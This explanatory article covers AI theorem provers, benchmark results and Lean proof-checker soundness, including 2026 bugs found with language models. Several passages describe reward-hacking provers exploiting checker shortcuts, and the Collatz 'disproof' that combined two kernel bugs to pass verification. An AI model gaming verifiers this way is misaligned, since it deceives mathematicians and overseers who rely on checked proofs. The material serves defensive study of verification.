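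Faults also remain after experts revise a whole benchmark. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh reviewed miniF2F by hand for *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) and released repaired statements and proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checkers on the two repaired editions and still certified eight findings in each, including three counterexamples.

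## Searching for a proof with learned models

Once an author has settled on the formal statement, someone or something must find a proof that the kernel accepts. In the proof that two odd numbers have an even sum, only one instruction needed an idea. Harder theorems need many such instructions, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with proof length. A learned prover uses a neural network to guess which proofs are worth trying, and the proof assistant rejects those that fail.

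### One tactic at a time

An unfinished Lean proof has a state, which lists the remaining goals and the hypotheses available for each. An instruction that changes the state is a tactic. de Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, compares tactics to moves in a game, and his example is a proof that the square of an odd number n is odd. After two tactics, the state contains a number k with n = 2k + 1, and the goal is in effect

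$$\exists j\;\,(2k+1)(2k+1) = 2j+1.$$

The model reads the state as text and predicts the next tactic, usually as several candidates with a probability for each. Lean runs a candidate and returns either an error message or a new state, and the proof is finished when the new state has no goals left. If the model proposes j = 2k² + 2k, the new goal is an equation that Lean's arithmetic tactic can prove. If it proposes j = k, Lean also accepts the step, but the new goal is (2k + 1)² = 2k + 1, which is false unless k = 0. Lean returns this goal without any indication that it can't be proved.

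A prover keeps a tree of states and must choose which one to work on next. A simple score for a state is the product of the probabilities of the tactics that led to it. This product shrinks with every step, which biases the search against long proofs, so BFS-Prover corrects for length. Other provers train a second network, called a value network or critic, to estimate how promising a state is. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys many variations on this design.

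A tactic often has to name an earlier theorem, and Mathlib contains more than 270,000 theorems. Automatic lemma selection predates language models. Isabelle's tool Sledgehammer picks facts that may be relevant to a goal, passes them to external automatic provers, and tries to rebuild inside Isabelle any proof they find. Because of that last step, users don't have to trust the external provers. Later systems learned from existing proofs which lemmas to select. ReProver, from 2023, retrieves theorems accessible at the current point in a Lean file and uses them to write the next tactic.

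### Whole proofs and repair

A language model can also write the whole proof at once. Lean then returns error messages, such as an unknown name on line 4 or a goal that the script left open, and the model uses them to write a corrected version. Baldur, an early system of this kind, gave the model its failed proof and the checker's error message.

A sketch is a proof with gaps, and it falls between these two approaches. The model divides the theorem into intermediate claims and writes "sorry" in place of each missing proof. If the sketch compiles, the theorem follows from those claims, so the prover can work on them separately. Some of the claims may be false, in which case the prover has to revise the sketch.

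Jiang and colleagues list published results on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a benchmark of school and olympiad mathematics. Five of these results show how much provers have improved.

| System | Date | Method | Budget per problem | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof Artifact Co-training | September 2021 | Tree search | 8 attempts | 29.2 |
| HyperTree Proof Search | May 2022 | Tree search | 64 attempts | 41.0 |
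| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | Division into subgoals | 8,192 attempts | 88.9 |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | Repeated refinement | No fixed total disclosed | 99.6 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | August 2025 | Whole proofs with repair | 1,024 attempts | 92.6 |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because an attempt in a tree search is a different unit from a complete written proof, and the systems used different versions of the problems and of Mathlib. Much of the rise may also come from using more computation.

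### Learning from accepted proofs

People have written too few formal proofs to train a strong prover, so developers also train provers on proofs that the provers generate. In expert iteration, the current model tries to prove many statements, and the developers train the next model on the proofs that the checker accepts. Each step of an accepted proof becomes a training example that pairs a proof state with a tactic that worked there.

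Reinforcement learning uses the checker's verdict as a reward, but one verdict on a long proof gives little information about which step went wrong. Process-verified reinforcement learning, one of the methods in Jiang and colleagues' survey, therefore also uses Lean to mark which tactics are locally valid and where the first failure occurs. This signal is still limited, because the useless move j = k above would count as valid.

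If a prover learns only from whether its proof attempts are accepted, it learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. It needs hard problems that it can sometimes solve. It also needs a sound checker, because it is rewarded for any proof the checker accepts, and de Moura warns that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut".

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published its methods in *Nature* in November 2025. The system combines a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that had learned chess and Go through self-play. According to *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a Gemini model first translated about one million problems from natural language into Lean. Over several weeks, AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove millions of formal problems, and each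 proof it found became training material.

Trying both to prove and to refute each statement makes translation errors less harmful. A mistranslated problem is still a definite statement, and the prover can learn from proving or refuting it. Vacuous statements are probably less useful for training, because the prover can succeed just by finding the contradiction in the hypotheses.

AlphaZero's search relies on two learned predictions. The policy gives each possible move a probability P, and the value estimates how well a position will turn out. The search explores many sequences of moves, and at each position it follows the move with the largest

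$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}.$$

Here Q is the average value found so far after that move, n is how many times the search has tried the move, N is how many times it has visited the position, and c is a weight. At first the policy largely decides which moves to try. As n grows, the second term shrinks and Q counts for more.

In AlphaProof the positions are Lean states and the moves are tactics. Unlike a move in a board game, one tactic can split a goal into several that must all be proved. Induction, for example, creates one goal for zero and another for the step from n to n + 1. domrigby (2025) explains in *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by the AlphaProof researcher Julian Schrittwieser, that the search then passes back the value of the hardest goal. If one goal has an estimated 90% chance of being proved and the other 10%, the tactic has at most a 10% chance of success,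 but averaging the two would give 50%.

People translated the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand. AlphaProof continued training during the contest, using variations of the problems that it generated itself. On a forum for Lean users, Rute (2024) relayed examples that DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli had given in a podcast: the same statement for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. A problem that the prover never solves gives it no accepted proofs to train on, but easier variants may give it some, and training on those can enable it to solve the original.

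AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including the hardest problem in the contest, but neither combinatorics problem. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Their score is only roughly comparable to those of human contestants, because some solutions took up to three days and contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours.

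### Specialised provers and general models

Specialised provers soon did better on competition problems. Aristotle, which combines a tree search with a component that reasons in ordinary prose, reached the gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Numina-Lean-Agent is a general-purpose coding agent with access to Lean and a theorem search tool, and it was not specially trained to prove theorems.

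The strongest research-level systems are now typically agents built around general models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro, according to Aarhus University, one of whose mathematicians helped evaluate one such system, AlphaProof Nexus. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes how this system combines a general model with older methods. The system keeps a shared population of Lean sketches with gaps. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro pick a sketch, use compiler messages to revise it over several rounds, and can call AlphaProof to fill a single gap. The search ends when a sketch without gaps passes validation. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that in a run on problem 125 from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when a step failed, the agent divided it into smaller lemmas and tried again.

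*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 formal Erdős statements at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. The nine statements belong to seven problems. Two of these problems remain open because the system settled only some parts or a variant.

Sometimes a general model supplies the idea and a specialized prover supplies the Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how Aristotle produced a formal proof in January 2026 based on a response from GPT-5.2 Pro. More recently, general models have written very large Lean developments themselves. Jiang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a group of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, with occasional high-level direction from people. The theorem had already been proved, so the project tested how well the agents could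 formalize an argument more than how well they could discover one.

### What a wrong guess costs

All these systems make many mistakes, such as choosing the wrong lemma or abandoning a promising state. As long as the statement is fixed and the checker and axioms are sound, these mistakes don't affect soundness.

Learned models affect completeness, the property that a search eventually finds a proof of every provable statement. Some older methods have this property within a limited logic. The resolution rule that John Alan Robinson published in 1965 will eventually find a contradiction in any inconsistent set of first-order formulas in the required form, provided that the search eventually takes every possible step. This may take impractically long. A learned prover gives up such a guarantee to find some proofs much sooner. If it keeps only the 32 most probable tactics at each state and the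 necessary one always ranks 33rd, it will never find the proof.

### Repeated attempts

If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the resampling formula gives a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ that at least one succeeds. With p = 0.01 and k = 300, this is about 95%. A prover that fails 99 times in 100 is therefore quite useful if attempts take little compute and the checker reliably identifies the successful one. A benchmark score based on many attempts may also be a poor measure of how often a single attempt succeeds. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score in the table above used 8,192 attempts per problem, which is enough to solve a problem 98% of the time even if only one attempt in 2,000 succeeds on average.

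This calculation often fails because p differs from problem to problem and nobody knows it in advance. If a prover always solves 1% of the problems in a collection and never solves the others, its average success rate is 1%, but 300 attempts on each problem solve only 1% of the collection. In a less extreme case, p is 2% for half the problems and 0 for the rest. The average is again 1%, and 300 attempts on each problem solve about half the collection.

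Failures are then evidence about which kind of problem one has. Before any attempt, a problem from the second collection has a 50% chance of being solvable. After 100 failures this falls to about 12%, and the next attempt has a 0.23% chance of success, compared with 1% for the first. Attempts sampled from the same model share its gaps in knowledge and its preferred approaches, even when each attempt uses fresh random choices. Some systems also deliberately share information between attempts. AlphaProof Nexus, for example, stores AlphaProof's results on each subgoal so that later attempts can reuse them. This can make a search more efficient, but the attempts are no longer independent.

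### FrontierMath Erdős

People who announce that a system has solved problems rarely report how many others it failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) fixed the list of problems in advance for *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He picked ones whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

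Fifty of the Lean statements come from Formal Conjectures, an open collection maintained by Google DeepMind. Where the collection had several versions of a statement, Bloom chose the one that best represented the problem. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each for faithfulness. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that errors may remain in those 18, since the organisers are not Lean experts, and says they were seeking further review.

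Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It can use Lean, Mathlib, a computer algebra system and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but not the internet. An attempt succeeds only if it produces a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. A separate program, Comparator, checks that the submission proves exactly the trusted statement, uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and passes Lean's kernel check again.

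A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the official run, but at a cost of $405, so it did not count. (The program that enforced the limit used another model's prices because Astra's were not yet public, and most of Astra's attempts spent between $545 and $572.)

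Erdős first considered that third conjecture, problem 1 on Bloom's list, in 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers up to N in which all subsets have different sums. The first n powers of two form such a set, with N = 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős asked whether N must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra's proof shows that N can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent configurations. The following table combines these attempts with the official run.

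| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unresolved | 0 of 172 | |

The successes cluster strongly by problem. Of the 192 attempts in the table, 14 succeeded, or 7.3%. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, three attempts on each of these 61 conjectures would have resolved about 12 of them, but Astra resolved five. On a first examination, the six disproofs of problem 74 contained only three distinct arguments, and the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

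This clustering also makes repeated attempts expensive. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per resolved conjecture. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five. Part of the difference comes from the larger budgets, so these figures don't isolate the effect of trying again.

### What a failed search shows

A failed search by a learned prover shows only that the prover did not find a proof with the search budget and library it had. An exhaustive search, which checks every possible proof up to a certain length, can establish that no proof that short exists, but learned provers examine only a tiny selection of those proofs.

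Other systems have succeeded where a prover failed. The prover h1, from *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), made 16 attempts at each of six Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had also worked on. On problem 125, which AlphaProof Nexus had solved, all 16 attempts ran into Lean's time limits. These failures are fairly weak evidence even about h1, since they are compatible, at the 95% level, with a success rate of up to 17% per attempt. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), Aristotle failed on two research papers after tens of hours. The system under test then proved all seven target theorems from those papers, by way of 258 lemmas and theorems.

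A prover may also find the right argument but fail to formalize it in Lean, particularly when Mathlib lacks a result that mathematicians would simply cite. An OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem, another of Erdős's questions, filled 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. According to Epoch AI, the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove one deep theorem from scratch. Few searches with a $300 limit could produce a proof that long, so the scores on FrontierMath Erdős may considerably understate the models' mathematical ability.

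Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks solutions from any source, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Astra had left 63 of the 68 unresolved, so at least 12 of those had solutions that it did not find.

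## Checking a proof

When a search succeeds, the kernel checks the candidate proof and either accepts or rejects it. How far an accepted proof can be trusted depends partly on the proof assistant's design. Some systems let programs create theorems only through the inference rules. Others store each complete proof as data that anyone can recheck.

### Theorems as a protected type

Milner built Edinburgh LCF around a programming language, ML, in which every value has a type, such as number or text. A programmer can define a new type and hide the means of making its values. LCF defines theorems as a type of this kind. Only the kernel can make theorems, and it provides one function for each inference rule. For example, one rule derives ψ from φ → ψ and φ. Its function takes two theorems, returns ψ as a theorem if they have the right shape, and otherwise reports an error. Users can write search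 procedures of any complexity that call these functions, and ML's compiler rejects code that would make a theorem in any other way.

An LCF-style system doesn't have to keep the steps of a proof, because a theorem's type shows that the inference rules produced it. Paulson's retrospective *50 years of proof assistants* (2025) quotes the LCF manual on how much this helped when large proofs filled a computer's memory. It still matters for big projects such as Flyspeck, which Adams's *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* describes. Flyspeck is the formal proof that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Flyspeck's main text alone took about 1.3 billion primitive inferences in HOL Light, an LCF-style system.

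Users of this design have to trust the kernel, the ML compiler and the language's protection of the theorem type. Adams warns that this protection can fail, for instance if a program can alter a theorem's statement after proving it. Checking someone else's result usually means rerunning their whole proof script in the same system. For Flyspeck, this includes about 5,000 hours of processing for some 23,000 inequalities, split across roughly 600 HOL Light sessions. A routine checks that the sessions are compatible and then adds their results to the main session as an axiom, so anyone who relies on the final theorem has to trust that routine too.

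### Proofs as stored data

Lean and Rocq turn every proof into an expression, the proof term. In these systems a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. A proof of φ → ψ is a function that turns any proof of φ into a proof of ψ. A proof that some c satisfies m + n = 2c is a pair of a number and a proof that the equation holds for it. When m and n are the odd numbers 2x + 1 and 2y + 1, the pair contains x + y + 1 and the algebra that establishes the equation.

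The kernel works out the type of the whole proof term and accepts the proof if this type matches the statement. Tactics only build proof terms, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness, as The Lean Language Reference points out.

A different program, written by different people, can also check a stored proof term. The de Bruijn criterion requires a proof assistant to produce proofs that a small, independent program can check. It is named after de Bruijn, whose Automath system stored proofs in this way from the late 1960s. If a system meets the criterion, a sceptic can trust a single checker, which they can choose or write themselves, instead of the system's tactics and main kernel.

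The minimum size of such a checker depends on the logic. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a Lean kernel has to infer types, evaluate expressions, decide when two expressions count as equal and check definitions of new data types. It may also have built-in routines for arithmetic and text. For example, the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 is just the claim that both sides evaluate to the same number, so the kernel checks it by doing the sum. For large numbers, the official kernel normally uses GMP, a general-purpose arithmetic library. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026), Lean now requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer because bugs in earlier versions could make Lean produce unsound results in corner cases.

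One system can combine both designs. Adams counts Rocq (then called Coq) among the LCF-style systems because it also protects its theorems behind a kernel, and some versions of HOL can record their inferences for export. But stored proofs have a clear advantage for someone who receives proofs from strangers, because the recipient can check them without running the sender's search procedures.

### Certificates for SAT solvers

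The same idea applies outside proof assistants to SAT solvers, which decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold. As with an SMT solver, anyone can check a satisfying choice of values by substituting it into the formula, so only an "unsatisfiable" answer needs a certificate.

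Take four clauses about two variables:

$$a \lor b,\qquad \lnot a \lor b,\qquad a \lor \lnot b,\qquad \lnot a \lor \lnot b.$$

No values of a and b satisfy all four clauses a ∨ b, ¬a ∨ b, a ∨ ¬b and ¬a ∨ ¬b, and a certificate for this needs only two lines. The first line is the claim that b must be true. To test it, the checker sets b to false. Then a ∨ b forces a to be true and ¬a ∨ b forces a to be false, and this contradiction confirms the line. The second line is the claim that the clauses contradict each other. With b true, a ∨ ¬b forces a to be true and ¬a ∨ ¬b forces a to be false, which confirms the second line.

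The solver may have tried thousands of guesses before it arrived at these lines, but the checker only has to follow forced consequences. Certificates in the LRAT format also list the clauses to use for each line, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

The 200-terabyte proof that Heule and Kullmann generated is a certificate of this kind. They and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour the positive whole numbers red and blue so that no solution of a² + b² = c² has all three numbers in the same colour. This is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A single colouring proves the first part, and the certificate proves the second. They also published a 68-gigabyte compressed form from which others can reconstruct the certificate. Anyone who relies on the result must also trust that the clauses express the colouring problem. This is fairly easy to see here, because each number needs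 one variable and each solution needs two clauses, one against three reds and one against three blues.

### The checks in the Lean manual

The chapter on validating proofs in The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest proof may contain mistakes, including bugs in its tactics. A malicious proof is designed to mislead its reader or exploit a fault in the system, and the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this class. Most such proofs contain no trick, but training rewards a prover for any exploit it finds. For that reason, Rute's main worry on the Lean forum in October 2025 was proofs from models trained by reinforcement learning.

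The chapter then describes four checks in increasing order of strictness. The simplest is to look in the editor for two blue check marks, which appear beside a theorem once Lean has understood the statement and the kernel has accepted a proof. They rule out an unfinished proof, a "sorry" in the theorem itself and accidental bugs in tactics. They still appear if an earlier lemma contains a "sorry", so the reader has to trust everything the file imports.

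The next check is to print the list of axioms that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean records every "sorry" as an axiom named sorryAx, so a gap in any lemma the theorem uses shows up in the list. A theorem that depends on an author's own axiom, like the 199 in ProverBench, is valid only if that axiom is sound. This check still relies on the honesty of the library authors, because Lean lets imported code use low-level functions to add a theorem that the kernel never examined, and such a theorem may leave nothing suspicious in the list.

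The tool lean4checker closes this gap. It reads the declarations and proofs that Lean stored while building the project and runs them all through the kernel again. This rules out theorems that bypassed the kernel, as well as some bugs in how Lean keeps track of proofs when it checks several at once. The protected type in an LCF-style system is meant to prevent such a bypass, whereas Lean depends on someone rechecking the stored proofs. The manual recommends doing so routinely in automated builds.

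This re-check assumes that the stored files have a valid structure, but an attacker could break that structure. It also assumes that building the project was safe. Lean tactics are programs that can do anything on the computer that runs them, and if they compromise it, later checks on that computer provide little assurance. Lean also lets authors define their own notation, so a malicious library could make a familiar-looking statement mean something else.

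Comparator, the program that checks submissions to FrontierMath Erdős, addresses all three problems. It builds the submitted solution and exports the proof terms in a sandbox that restricts what the code can read and change. Outside the sandbox, it validates the exported file, compares the theorem with the user's version in a trusted file, and replays the proofs. Its settings file, described on Lean's package index, Reservoir, lists the theorems to check and the axioms to permit.

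Users still have to trust the sandbox and the statement file. An older version of Comparator used only Lean's own kernel to check proofs, so users had to trust that too. Comparator can now also use nanoda, an independent checker, but the example settings on Reservoir leave it off. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists two soundness bugs that affected people who used Comparator without an external checker.

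The manual describes Comparator as necessary only in high-risk cases, and its newest version adds "unaligned AI" to the examples of these. It is not entirely clear whether an ordinary AI-written proof that nobody has read counts as high-risk, though the manual also classes such a proof as malicious. If a pipeline accepts many of these proofs, it is safer to run Comparator on every result that someone will rely on.

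Running it on every failed attempt would be wasteful, and faster tools exist for use during a search, including one from the company Axiom. According to Axiom's *verify proof*, the tool trusts the Lean environment so that it can handle many proofs, and a sufficiently creative adversary can exploit this. Axiom refers users with untrusted code to slower checks that run in isolation.

### When compiled code does the calculation

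Some proofs consist mostly of calculation. To prove that a large number is prime, for instance, one can write a primality test in Lean, prove it correct, and have the kernel evaluate it on that number. The kernel evaluates expressions by the rules of the logic, which may take far too long. Lean's native evaluation avoids this delay by compiling the test to machine code, running it, and having the kernel accept the answer as an axiom.

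When a Lean proof uses native evaluation, the trusted base includes the compiler and some less obvious code. Lean lets programmers give a function two definitions, one for proofs and a faster one for compiled programs, and does not check that they agree. Suppose the definition of f used in proofs gives f(0) = 1, but the fast version returns 0. The kernel can prove f(0) = 1, native evaluation adds f(0) = 0 as an axiom, and 0 = 1 follows. A programmer can cause this contradiction by accident, by forgetting an unusual case when writing the fast version.

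Up to Lean 4.28, every native evaluation relied on a single axiom, Lean.trustCompiler. Since version 4.29, the standard tactics add a separate axiom for each calculation, so the list of axioms shows which results the compiler supplied. Neither lean4checker nor Comparator can check these calculations, because they have no access to the compiler. Anyone who needs these tools to check the whole proof has to avoid native evaluation, even if the proof becomes much slower.

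Lean's tactic bv_decide, which proves statements about fixed-length strings of bits, passes the problem to a SAT solver and then checks the solver's LRAT certificate by native evaluation, which runs compiled Lean code. The user has to trust the compiler but not the solver. The Lean Language Reference describes this use of native evaluation as generally trustworthy because the additional code is fixed and vetted. If a proof's author can apply native evaluation to anything, the user has to trust every fast definition in every imported library.

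### Independent checkers for Lean

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, separately from Lean's official C++ kernel. Lean4Lean is a less independent alternative because Carneiro derived it directly from the C++ code. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Lean4Lean therefore probably shares some of the official kernel's bugs.

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs checkers on the same collection of proofs. Joachim Breitner announced in February 2026 that it had five separate checkers. By late November, it listed 36 entries, including variants of the same program and checkers written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. The test collection contained 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases with no expected answer. The table shows five of the entries.

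| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 0 | 150 | 33.7 min |
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 150 | 63 s |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 148 | 16.0 min |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 0 | 143 | 40.3 min |
| rpylean | Python | 4 | 148 | 96 s |

(The times are estimates of processor time, calculated from the number of instructions.)

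Accepting an invalid proof is much worse than rejecting a valid one, and the arena ranks checkers accordingly. Lean4Lean rejected seven valid proofs, including a 1.5-gigabyte file named navier-stokes-euler that the official kernel accepts. A user would have to investigate such a rejection but wouldn't come to believe anything false. Nine of the 36 entries, including rpylean, made the more serious error of accepting at least one invalid proof. Checking Mathlib quickly shows little about whether a checker is sound, since nearly everything in Mathlib is presumably correct.

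A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because developers can download most of the tests and correct their programs until they pass. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* describes one test, which contains a proof of a contradiction that nanoda accepted until someone fixed the checker. The score shows that a checker avoids known mistakes, but the next soundness bug will probably be one that nobody has written a test for. A second checker helps catch unknown mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones.

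Independent re-checking is now fast. The official kernel takes about half an hour to check all of Mathlib, and several other checkers take less than two minutes. A project that already exports its proofs for Comparator has little reason to skip the second check.

### Checkers with correctness proofs

A correctness proof can show that a checker follows the rules of its logic on every possible input, whereas tests can only find faults. Three projects have pursued such proofs for different proof assistants.

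Candle is a version of HOL Light with a machine-checked proof that its kernel creates only theorems that are true in its logic. The proof covers the machine code because Candle relies on CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of ML. *50 years of proof assistants* explains how CakeML's developers avoided trusting an ordinary compiler. They began with a tiny compiler written in pure logic, proved it correct and used it to build larger ones, until they had a compiler in both source and assembly form and a proof that the two are equivalent.

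MetaRocq contains a formal definition of most of Rocq's logic, written in Rocq, and a checker proved to follow that definition. The proof assumes that evaluating an expression always terminates. Proving this inside Rocq would in effect prove Rocq's consistency, and Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof if Rocq is consistent.

Lean4Lean is at an earlier stage. Carneiro reported that it could check all of Mathlib 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel, so it is practical to use. But a fault in the parts his proofs don't cover could still make it accept a false theorem.

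Even with a verified checker, users still have to trust that the logic is sound and that the formal definition of its rules matches the logic they have in mind, which is another question of faithfulness. They also have to trust the proof assistant that checked the checker's correctness proof, which may be the same one the checker was built for. A bug in Lean's kernel could in principle cause it to accept a wrong proof about Lean4Lean, though this is unlikely to happen by accident.

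A proof checker also depends on the software and hardware that run it. In September 2026 Lean's developers fixed a memory-management fault in the runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses. An attacker could have used the fault to make the official kernel accept a proof of a contradiction. According to The Lean Language Reference, kernels that don't use this runtime were not affected. Lean4Lean does use it, and a proof about Lean4Lean's source code doesn't cover the runtime. Candle's proof extends to the machine code but assumes that the processor executes each instruction correctly.

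## When a proof checker accepts a false theorem

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. The usual way to demonstrate one is to prove False, a built-in statement that implies every other statement and has no proof if the logic is consistent.

For most of its history, Lean had few soundness bugs, which let a proof checker accept a false theorem. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that re-checking exported proofs with several checkers served Lean users well for years. In 2026, language models became good at finding soundness bugs, and developers had to fix a cluster of them in Lean's kernel, its independent checkers and other proof assistants.

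### A clean result in March

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, using tips from experts, searched several proof checkers for ways to prove False. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in Lean4Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel. That month de Moura, who created Lean, said that some independent kernel had caught every earlier soundness bug.

The model found no bugs in the official kernel with the tips it was given, but this was weak evidence that the kernel was sound, just as a failed search for a proof is weak evidence that no proof exists. In July and August, people working with language models reported five ways to make the official kernel accept False, one of them through the runtime. Most of those faults were presumably already there in March.

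### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has settled it in nearly a century. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, one of the developers of Candle, published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

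de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to two unrelated faults. The fault in the official kernel concerned data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by generating an auxiliary type. If a parameter played no part in building the type's values, it disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked what the author had put in its place. An expression that broke the typing rules could sit there unnoticed and lead to a proof of False.

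Writing the definition in the normal way wouldn't trigger this, because Lean's front end, which prepares source code for the kernel, does check that expression. The file instead used a metaprogram (code that runs while Lean builds a project) to send the definition directly to the kernel.

nanoda did check the expression that the official kernel ignored. But the week-old version had a fault of its own: it didn't verify a type name in expressions that extract one component of a structure. The "disproof" placed an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted exactly where the official kernel didn't look.

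Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released it the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported the fault in nanoda, and it had been fixed a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner hypothesizes that strong enough models had become available.

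De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the file needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. This holds for accidental errors. If each of two checkers accepts a particular kind of accidental error one time in a thousand, and they fail independently, both accept it one time in a million. That multiplication doesn't apply to an attacker who deliberately searches for a file that both accept, and who needs one exploitable bug in each checker and a way to combine the two.

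The bug in Lean's kernel made this combination unusually easy. Lean's notice of the fix (2026) warns that, because of the nature of the bug, a proof could exploit it together with unrelated bugs in an external checker. The official kernel checked nothing in the place the bug affected, so an attacker could put anything there that a second checker handled wrongly. Many other bugs probably leave an attacker less freedom.

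Lean4Lean would not have helped, because it had inherited the official kernel's fault. Strictly speaking, de Moura's statement from March still holds after the Collatz case, since the current nanoda has neither fault. But anyone who had last updated nanoda eight days earlier would have seen two checkers accept a false theorem.

### More bugs in July and August

The Collatz file was the second case in a week. In a release on 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. While building a proof, Lean uses placeholders for temporary assumptions, which a finished declaration must not contain. The kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for "opaque" declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. According to Lean's release notes (2026), an attacker could exploit the gap only from a metaprogram running in the same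 process as the kernel, where more direct ways to cheat already existed. The bug did not affect Comparator.

The developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. Lean's notes for 10 August 2026 list twelve changes. Five fix soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and one fixes a possible soundness bug. The other six add defensive checks or repair faults that nobody knows how to exploit. The two bugs that could get past Comparator without an external checker were the Collatz bug and a failure to recognize some ways of writing the level of propositions, the lowest in Lean's hierarchy of types.

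Later in August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found using the company's internal models. Lean's notes for 21 August 2026 describe the fixes.

One of the bugs was in how the kernel stores which expressions it has found to be equal. If it had confirmed that a equals b and that b equals c, it would also report that a equals c. That conclusion is true, but the kernel's equality test is incomplete and might have failed to confirm it without the two earlier checks. The same check could therefore give different results at different times. Selsam's input used this to produce a data type whose reasoning rules contradicted each other. An OpenAI agent then built two distinct exploits, and nanoda rejected both.

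Another involved the difference between proofs and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. One proof that "some number exists" may use 0 and another may use 1, so if users could extract the number from a proof, 0 = 1 would follow. The kernel blocks this by first asking whether a value is a proof. In some unusual cases it couldn't tell, and it took the answer to be no when it should have rejected the expression. The developers fixed the test and then had to fix it again, because another file contained a copy of the old version. (A comment in that file said that it should use the shared test.)

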